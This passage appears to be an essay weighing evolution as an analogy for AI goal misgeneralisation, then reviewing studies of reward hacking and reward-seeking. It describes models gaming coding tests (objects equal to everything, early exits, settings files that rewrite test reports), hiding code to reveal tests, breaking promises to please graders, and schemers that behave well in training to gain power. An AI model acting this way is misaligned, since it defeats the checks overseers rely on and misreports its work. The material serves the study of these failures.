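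The other reason applies mainly to biology. Early humans could not learn about DNA from their senses, so a desire for fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA, and the genome has limited room for such models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that machine learning seems to differ because gradient descent sets a network's weights directly.

### From condoms to ice cream

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) relies mainly on the third step. Soares expects AI systems to become able at some point to do well in fields far from anything in their training, just as humans reached the moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' abilities will carry over to the new fields but their good behaviour will not. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not reason about fitness.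 Humans can reason about fitness, but they still invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares argues that abilities carry over better than aims because reality corrects bad reasoning in much the same way everywhere. False beliefs make an agent worse at almost any task, so many different tasks teach the same lessons. Nothing comparable corrects an aim. Someone who wants descendants and someone who wants good meals both gain from learning chemistry, but learning it gives neither a reason to adopt the other's aim.

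This difference is real, and it fits Hume's view that reason corrects beliefs and means but cannot supply an aim. However, it shows only that better reasoning won't repair a bad aim, not that the aim was bad to begin with or that a good one wouldn't last. For those conclusions, Soares relies on the further claim that an AI system with almost any goal will do better if nobody can switch it off. He infers that a more capable system will tend to get around training that taught it to accept being switched off. Human evolution offers no clear parallel to this, so the claim needs separate support.

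Soares also argues that a model's good answers to moral questions offer little reassurance. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect cleverer chimpanzees to eat for the sake of fitness instead of from hunger. Soares admits the inconvenient consequence that most of the advance evidence is already available and doubters will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

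In 2025 Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI indifferent to people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would tend to die as a side effect.

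The chapter on evolution is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* lists the chapter's examples as ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception and the peacock's tail. In its paraphrase, the lesson is that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what that mind will want in other conditions. Transformer's *Book Review* focuses on sucralose, which it says someone who designed natural selection would neither have intended nor expected.

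That is a different argument from the one about condoms, because people could understand fitness and still not want it even if their wants were easy to foresee. How well anyone could have foreseen those wants depends on what else they knew. Someone who knew only that selection favours fitness would not have predicted sucralose. But someone who also knew how the sweet receptor works could have predicted that people would enjoy any harmless molecule that fits it, and someone who had watched people eat honey and cream could have made a fair guess at ice cream.

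Wants are therefore hard to predict from the selection criterion and easier to predict from the mechanism. For AI, the argument then depends mainly on how little developers know about what goes on inside their networks, and evolution illustrates what such ignorance can lead to. The book does acknowledge this ignorance. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes a passage in which the book describes engineers as having grown AI after failing to craft it. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book barely justifies the step from strange preferences in organisms to strange preferences in AI systems. That seems fair if evolution is the only support for the step.

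### Selection without a target

Sotala, whose moth keeper bred for paleness rather than fitness, rejects the first step of the argument. On this view, selection favours particular traits, and the favoured traits keep changing. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote and kill off their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. The antidote then becomes wasteful too, and once it has disappeared, making the toxin is an advantage again. By contrast, a developer who trains a network to recognise pictures rewards right answers throughout. Sotala argues that if evolution is evidence about AI at all, it suggests that a system will go on wanting whatever its developers consistently selected for, as humans still want sex and care about their children.

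The obvious reply is that, by this reasoning, AI training would have no target either. Each step of gradient descent reduces the error on one batch of examples. When a program learns Go by playing against versions of itself, the tactics that training favours change as its opponents improve, yet everyone would say that the target is to win. Similarly, selection favoured whichever moths survived and bred better, which were dark ones in sooty cities and pale ones elsewhere. Sotala answers that the bacteria are more like a Go program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

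This disagreement need not be settled, because Sotala accepts a weaker version of the argument, that a drive that spread because of its effects keeps operating when conditions change and the effects disappear. Sotala objects only to the stronger claim that the result is bound to be unrecognisable. The kibbutz children's lack of interest in one another illustrates the weaker version well, whether or not selection had a target. The idea that selection has no aims gives developers little reassurance, because developers do have aims that their systems could fail to follow.

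*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Like developers, breeders decide what they want, check what they get and change their methods if they don't like it. That is a good reason to expect training to leave smaller gaps than natural selection does between what is selected for and what results.

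Even if AI training is more like breeding than natural selection, that isn't a reason to expect no proxy pursuit, because breeders also judge by behaviour. Suppose that out of 100 dogs, 40 are gentle, 20 would bite but are too frightened of the breeder, and 40 bite. If the breeder keeps the 60 that don't bite, the share of gentle dogs rises from 40% to 67%, but the share of frightened ones also rises, from 20% to 33%, so there are still two gentle dogs for every frightened one. To do better, the breeder needs a test in which the two kinds behave differently, such as leaving the dogs with someone they don't fear. Unlike natural selection, a breeder can suspect a problem and design a test for it.

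### Genomes, brains and weights

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects that the comparison pairs the wrong processes. Evolution changes genomes, which build brains, and the brains then learn on their own. The table compares these two biological processes with gradient descent.

| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
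| What changes | Gene frequencies in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights of one network |
| What drives the change | Differences in reproduction | Rewards and errors of prediction | A measure that developers choose |
| Time per step | A generation | A fraction of a second | One batch of examples |
| What lasts | Genes | Whatever others learn from the person | The trained weights |

Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which selection adjusts the genome once. In most animals, everything the brain has learned disappears at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change does. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities increased so suddenly, and argues that AI training has no similar untapped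 source of progress, because developers already use most of their computing power for the learning itself.

Another of Pope's points matters more for the question of aims. Nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment, yet the argument from evolution treats that environment as training and the modern world as deployment. A forager 50,000 years ago and an office worker now have the same kind of brain, trained separately on different experiences. Any difference in what they want is weak evidence about what one trained network will do when its surroundings change.

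This argument is correct about most of what people want, since they learn it from the world they grow up in. It is less convincing about the underlying reward system, which genes build much as they did for foragers and which now meets new conditions. Adults also encounter new things after most of their learning is done. A forty-year-old can enjoy sucralose at the first sip, and a couple can understand why the contraceptive pill is useful without having grown up with it.

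Learning within a lifetime, which Pope believes is the better model for AI training, also leaves a gap between the training signal and what the learner comes to want. The brain's training signal is reward, but most of the students Weijers asked turned down the experience machine. People can also become attached to things that only accompanied a reward, such as cues for a drug. So changing the model does not undermine step 4. It does make the gap look less alarming, because people's learned wants usually have some recognisable connection with what once rewarded them, and most of us are glad that people end up caring about their friends instead of about reward.

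According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's result would have to create an inner learner whose training signal does not refer to human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this an absurd way to build anything. Current practice is far from that billionfold difference, but supervision is a matter of degree. AI systems that gather and refine their own training data are less supervised, and Pope considers this the riskier of two ways AI progress might suddenly speed up, the other being AI systems doing AI research.

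Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) reviews the whole dispute, presenting the case that abilities generalise further than alignment and then the case for the opposite view. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much the AI will act by itself and how closely people will supervise it. If that is right, many of the disputants have different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

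Pope also suggests running experiments instead of arguing by analogy. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, which make 88 pairs, and proposes picking a pair and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective. He expects little interference in most pairs, except where the method depends on a network's internal structure.

### Counting people

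Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts the comparison and argues that it favours the optimists. Cannell estimates that humans have been more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence regularly turned animals against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that stopped breeding, but nobody has found any. Cannell concedes that this evidence is biased, since we would not be here to discuss it if our ancestors had died out that way.

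Critics reply in the comments that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not large populations. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also reduces everyone's reproduction, by 20% once the whole population has it. After the gene spreads to everyone, average reproduction is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of its old level, and a population that had just been replacing itself shrinks by 12% a generation. Cannell answers that selection between groups and species works against genes like this, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

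The critics are right about the biology, because most selection happens within species. Measured by relative gene frequency, a typical person falls far short of what they could achieve, as unfilled donor places at sperm banks show. But Cannell has a point that a designer who wanted lots of humans, and knew nothing about gene frequencies, would have been very pleased with the last 10,000 years. Whether the result counts as a success therefore depends on which quantity we use to represent the designer's aim, and evolution doesn't settle that because it had no aim.

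The success may also be temporary. World fertility has now fallen to about replacement level, so the population numbers that impressed Cannell reflect centuries when pursuing the proxies still led to large families.

Humans haven't stopped wanting children, though. Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% had children or wanted them. People also limited their families long before the pill. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Sotala takes such cases to show that people have always weighed children against other things and still do. However, infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because a woman must first go through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Modern methods removed most of that burden, so their large effect is unsurprising.

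Defenders of the evolution argument also reply that parents love their children, not their children's genes, and would presumably still love a child if someone replaced the child's DNA. But parental love is also a proxy that has stayed close enough to genetic fitness to serve it for a very long time.

Cannell admits that the comparison has an important limit because it is with a whole species, in which some people care a great deal about having descendants even if others don't care at all. If a single AI system suddenly took over the world, that would be more like giving one medieval person unlimited magical power and hoping that person wanted what selection had favoured. Cannell considers that scenario much more dangerous, but expects many AI systems to share power.

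### A concept that came too late

Early humans had no concept of fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it by attaching a desire to that concept. Carlsmith, writing shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, makes this point against Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before the training meant to shape their behaviour. Developers can then try to attach motives to those concepts.

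Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, and claims only that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape what the system ends up wanting. Soares could reply that humans eventually learned the concept of fitness and it changed nothing. But they learned it when almost all the selection was over. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, some six or seven generations ago, and the idea of inclusive fitness dates only from the 1960s. The human case shows that learning about a target doesn't by itself make anyone want it, but not what happens when strong selection continues for a long time on creatures that already understand the target, which is closer to the position of a language model in training.

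This is the most damaging objection, because it removes one of the main reasons humans ended up with proxies. The other reason still applies, since even for a system that understands its target, it may be easier to pursue something simpler that usually goes along with that target.

Carlsmith still thinks that AI systems could have strange motives, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at relying on such systems once they are cleverer than people. They disagree about how much strangeness is tolerable. An AI system with unlimited power to remake the world would need almost exactly the right values, but one that follows instructions mainly needs to refuse to seize power or to resist correction, and it might do that reliably for reasons no human would recognise. So even a reliable estimate of how far an AI system's aims would differ from its designers' would not be enough to determine how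 dangerous the system was.

### Selection on people who understand it

An earlier work by the same writer imagines the missing experiment. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks us to freeze human technology at its present level and let natural selection run for vastly longer on people who know about evolution. What would their descendants want? Carlsmith describes three possibilities:

- They might value fitness itself, or the spread of their genes.
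- They might value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without ever aiming at fitness.
- They might have quite different long-term goals and pursue fitness only as a way to gain power for those goals later.

A mild example of the last possibility would be a sect whose members had large families so that their faith would one day outnumber all others. Its AI counterpart is what Carlsmith calls a schemer, a system that performs well in training in order to gain power afterwards. The three kinds of people might have the same number of children for thousands of years, until circumstances changed. People who simply wanted children would keep having them even if it no longer spread their genes, while the sect might stop as soon as its faith outnumbered the others.

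Carlsmith makes no firm prediction and lists several flaws in the comparison. Selection acts on genomes and not directly on values, culture changes what people want, and nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to an AI system's chance to escape. The comparison would be closer if selection could act directly on whole brains.

Evidence about fertility slightly supports the second possibility, at least as the first stage. Selection may already be strengthening people's desire for children, and it can do so in small steps. A desire to spread one's genes would require more change, since hardly anyone has even a weak version of it. Gradient descent also works in small steps, so it too might strengthen a nearby motive before producing the intended one. But which motives are nearby depends on the network, so the thought experiment can't identify them.

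Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that training a capable, goal-directed AI with standard methods would produce a schemer. He bases this estimate on a long analysis of how training works, which relies very little on human evolution.

### How much one case can support

Many cases support the second step of the argument, because nearly every animal with wants seems to want proxies for fitness. Humans are the only case for the third step, since only they could have adopted fitness itself as a goal, and they did not.

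A single case is weak evidence of how often a process that creates intelligence fails to pass on its target. Suppose that before looking at humans we considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one failure, our best estimate of the rate would be two thirds, but we could be 95% sure only that it was between 16% and 99%. Even this assumes that evolution and AI training are the same kind of process, which Pope denies. The less alike they are, the less the human case should change our estimate for AI training.

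Human evolution can show that a process that selects by results may produce a capable mind that understands what the process favoured but doesn't want it. It can't show how likely this is in a neural network, or how much the network's wants would differ from what training favoured. A taste for ice cream and love of one's children are both proxies for reproductive success, but a designer might strongly object to one and fully accept the other.

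To get from there to expecting disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares need a premise about AI itself: that training will leave a gap between intended and actual goals, that developers will fail to notice it, and that it will grow more harmful as the system becomes more capable. The example of condoms doesn't establish this. Their opponents, in turn, need more than a list of differences between evolution and training. The first commenter on Soares's post observes that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between the two, so it is more useful to ask which differences a given method exploits. Concepts learned early in training help only if training attaches motives to them, and supervision helps only if supervisors can tell good motives from behavior that looks the same, as a dog breeder would need to tell a gentle dog from a frightened one.

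## How trained AI models come to pursue proxies

Researchers can save copies of an AI model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. By testing each one, they can see when the model began to pursue a proxy and what it had learned about the proxy by then. No one can test our ancestors this way at successive stages of their evolution.

Most of the relevant training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model is in roughly the same position as a rat learning to press a lever.

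### An agent that ran past the coin

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play a simple video game. It was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of the right output for the wrong reason.

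Running right was a proxy for reaching the coin, much as growing up together was a proxy for kinship, because the agent could always do both at once in training. The agent gave no sign of representing the coin as something it was missing. Its weights no longer changed after training, so it couldn't learn from the failure. In Dennett's terms, it had changed from a Skinnerian creature to a Darwinian one.

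Later work tries to predict such failures. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They suggest that salient features influence what the agents then pursue.

### Reward hacking

Language models have more ways to go wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way that fails the designer's intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the gap for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* as:

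Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*)

Here *r*\* is what the answer is really worth to the developers and *r̃* is the score it gets. A worthless program that passes every test has a value of 0 and a score of 1, so the gap is −1. Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels by what they exploit:

- surface features that graders tend to like, such as length or flattery
- the route to an answer, as when a model invents reasoning that ends in the right result
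- the blind spots of the grader itself
- the surroundings, as when a model rewrites the tests

They describe models as moving up these levels as they grow more capable. The levels rank hacks by their target, so this apparently smooth progression may not reflect what the model understands. A model could tamper with a test and understand what it was doing no better than the agent that ran past the coin.

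### Learning what the tests miss

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, set out to measure that understanding as it developed. They trained a coding model with 14 billion weights on 3,200 programming-contest problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its code passed. They deliberately left three loopholes in the tests. The code could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it matches every right answer. It could also end the run early in a way that looks like success, or add a settings file that changes how the testing software reports results.

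The model saw only the problem statements. A complete set of tests, which played no part in the reward, showed whether the code worked. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. By the end of training, the model's pass rate was 86% on the flawed tests and 12% on the complete ones, down from a peak of 49% around step 100. About 65% of its solutions were hacks.

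To find out what the model understood during training, the team showed every checkpoint the same problems with the same ready-made solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked it whether the code solved the problem, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass while failing the task. Two other AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and human checkers agreed with them about 92% of the time.

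Clear judgements of correctness passed the study's threshold at about step 27, predictions about the tests at step 47, and explanations of the loopholes at step 103. Hacking became sustained (at least a quarter of solutions at two checks in a row) only at about step 164.

A high score for the first of these stages, correctness assessment, doesn't show that the model recognised hacks as wrong. The grading scale rewards a clear, well-argued assessment, so a model that confidently calls a hack correct can score highly. At step 40, well after the supposed onset of this stage, the model treated 82% of the sample hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged only 11% as wrong. It acknowledged 34% as wrong at step 80, 52% at step 140 and 74% at step 200. By this stricter measure, the model still recognised about half the hacks before it hacked regularly, but only a few dozen steps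 before, rather than over a hundred.

Occasional hacks appeared even earlier. In one series of examples, the model at step 40 used an object that equals everything, reasoning that this ensured a match with the target. At step 80 it was unsure whether the trick counted. By step 140 it noted that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and decided to submit it for that reason. In this case, the model found the proxy by chance, came to understand it later, and only then used it heavily.

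Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a gradual shift from blind to knowing proxy pursuit, because it happens within one system on one kind of task. But the curves are averages over many problems, so they could change gradually even if the shift on each problem is sudden. If the model recognises half the hacks, it may half understand all of them, or fully understand some and misread the rest.

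### Forecasting the hacking

Beigi and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, the share of sample hacks on which the model's answers earned at least 4 out of 5 on every question. They then used 200 checkpoints saved before sustained hacking began to check whether this score predicted hacking 20 steps later. The table shows the later hack rate.

| Grasp of the gap now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
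|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely hacked but understood the loopholes well soon hacked more than one that already hacked often but understood them poorly. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that both measures just rise together over time. But neighbouring checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate training runs would.

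The direct questions also revealed more than the model's visible reasoning did. About a third of the loophole explanations they drew out never appeared in the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. But the questions mention a limited test program and a possible mismatch, so they may prompt thoughts the model doesn't have while it works. Still, early checkpoints did much worse with the same wording, so training must have changed something.

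Model size also mattered. A version with 1.5 billion weights ended with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, while one with 7 billion ended with a score of 0.62 and a rate of 48%. There could be a threshold between the two sizes, or both measures could rise steeply with size, and only testing models of intermediate size would show which.

### Changing the grader

At about step 180, when 40% of solutions were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different grader. When they closed two loopholes and left one open, 85% to 91% of a copy's hacks soon used the open one. The model's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did.

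When another copy of the model was trained on the complete tests, its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its score for understanding the gap barely changed, at about 0.73. When the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Rewarding honest work had stopped the hacking without removing the knowledge behind it. Random rewards did remove that knowledge, lowering the score to about 0.15, the level of an honest model.

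These switches resemble the devaluation test on rats, except that the rats got no food during the test, while each copy of the model kept receiving rewards from its new grader. Trial and error could therefore have led each copy to the remaining loophole. The early rise in explanations suggests, but does not prove, that more than trial and error was involved.

### Removing a direction

A model's internal state while it reads a text is a long list of numbers, its activations. For each of the three abilities, Beigi and colleagues averaged the activations from cases where the model's answers scored high, averaged those from cases where they scored low, and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction, *v*, stands for the ability. To remove it from an activation *h*, they computed:

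*h*′ = *h* − α · (*v*·*h* / |*v*|²) · *v*

The number α sets how much to remove. If *v* = (2, 0) and *h* = (3, 1), the part of *h* that lies along *v* is (3, 0), so α = 1 removes all of it and leaves (0, 1).

Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. The model's accuracy on coding problems without a test program fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction linked to successful coding cut it to 44%, so the intervention did not just make the model worse at programming. However, solutions that passed the flawed tests by partly honest work also became rarer, and ordinary failures became more common. Knowing what a test checks is useful for passing it honestly as well as for cheating, and Beigi and colleagues accept that the directions seem to govern how the model deals with tests in general.

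### Giving models conflicting beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, came closer to testing what goal a model pursues. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

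They did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, so there is no behaviour to imitate. If *R* is how often a copy uses a style, the measure is:

gap = *R*(grader likes it, users don't) − *R*(grader dislikes it, users do)

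The researchers had to describe both the grader's taste and the users' taste. In early trials they described only one, and models concluded that everyone else shared it. A shift towards the grader's style could then have been an attempt to please users.

To check their method, the team trained three models, each to please a different known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It worked for the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four settings, perhaps because the original model already did.

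The main experiment used four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When two of those other parties disagreed, the checkpoints' preference between them changed comparatively little or not at all. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. But the shift toward the grader was clear on only two of the four task sets that the researchers examined most closely.

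The most striking results came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

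During training, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it believed the grader valued. The effect of this belief on how often it kept its word grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, the late checkpoint kept its word more often than the early one, so training had not simply made it lie more. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

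Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained in a setting that rewarded cheating on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so training had apparently taught them something broader than those particular cheats.

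The o3 result comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the method needs more adjustment.

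### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

A model can earn high rewards by learning what works in each setting, without thinking about a grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore when training should favour seeking reward, and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

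Training on more kinds of task can favor a general habit of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that each suit one kind of task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over the kinds of task. Each trick improves only with practice on its own kind of task. The general habit also improves with practice on other kinds, though each of those attempts helps only a fifth as much. With 10 kinds of task, each trick gets the equivalent of 100 practice attempts and the general habit gets 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 280. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 208, so the general habit's advantage grows from about threefold to about twentyfold.

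In the toy model of this competition, enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare, provided it gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. The post lists several unrealistic assumptions in the model, including that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other. A commenter adds that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking.

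That objection matters because a habit of working out what the user really wants would carry over too. Variety favours general strategies over local ones, but it doesn't favour one general strategy over another when both earn the same score. Their scores differ only if some of the graders reward the wrong thing, as the flawed coding tests did.

### Knowledge before pursuit

The comparison with evolution holds up well for the way traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average from one round of selection to the next:

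change = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is each individual's success, *w̄* is the average success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and success go together. In the dog-breeding example, a fifth of the dogs were too frightened to bite, and the breeder kept 60% of all dogs. The covariance is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.08, and 0.08/0.6 = 0.13, which is the rise from 20% to 33%. In a small simulated learner, a trait that was only correlated with good actions also became more common, although it was not part of the reward.

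The same analysis implies that a trait cannot spread if it appears in none of the model's outputs, however useful it would be. So the outcome of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model can already do at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics that show this dependence.

Humans developed the concept of fitness only after selection had shaped their wants. A language model, by contrast, learns from its training text about students who cheat, officials who game their targets and AI models that exploit their graders before it receives any reward. This knowledge can then help cause the model to pursue proxies.

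The experiments support this only in part. Beigi and colleagues saw the understanding of loopholes grow during reward training, though the concepts it drew on were presumably older. Højmark and colleagues did not observe the beginning of reward-seeking, because their early o3 checkpoint already showed it. In a separate set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of cases and acted to satisfy them in about 40%.

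Models learn the concept of a grader as early as they learn concepts such as honesty. This complicates Carlsmith's argument that developers can attach motives to concepts that models learn early, because a flawed reward can attach a motive to the concept of a grader instead.

### From a representation to a goal

A person can understand a loophole without wanting to use it, as a security engineer may know every weakness in a bank's systems and have no wish to rob it. The clearest example of this difference in Beigi and colleagues' results is the copy trained on the complete tests, which could still explain the loopholes but used them in only 3% of its solutions. One of their smaller models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, understood the gap better than the main model but hacked less. Their measures therefore show that a model can represent the proxy, and the removal of the directions suggests that the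 representation affects what the model does, but neither establishes that passing the tests is the model's goal.

The belief experiments provide stronger evidence because they show actions changing with what the model expects the grader to reward. But they don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Training on the documents could also have altered the models in ways nobody checked. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, which are very different from weeks of independent work.

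Similar behaviour also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

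A fuller counterpart of the rat experiments would change the value of the reward as well as the way to get it. Højmark and colleagues did the equivalent of telling the model that the levers had swapped, and it switched levers. None of these studies did the equivalent of making the food worthless. Researchers could use the same kind of documents to convince one copy of a model that its scores no longer affect it or anything else, and then see whether it still breaks its promise to please the grader. A model that stopped would have been seeking approval for its consequences, while one that carried on might value approval for its own sake or be acting out of habit.
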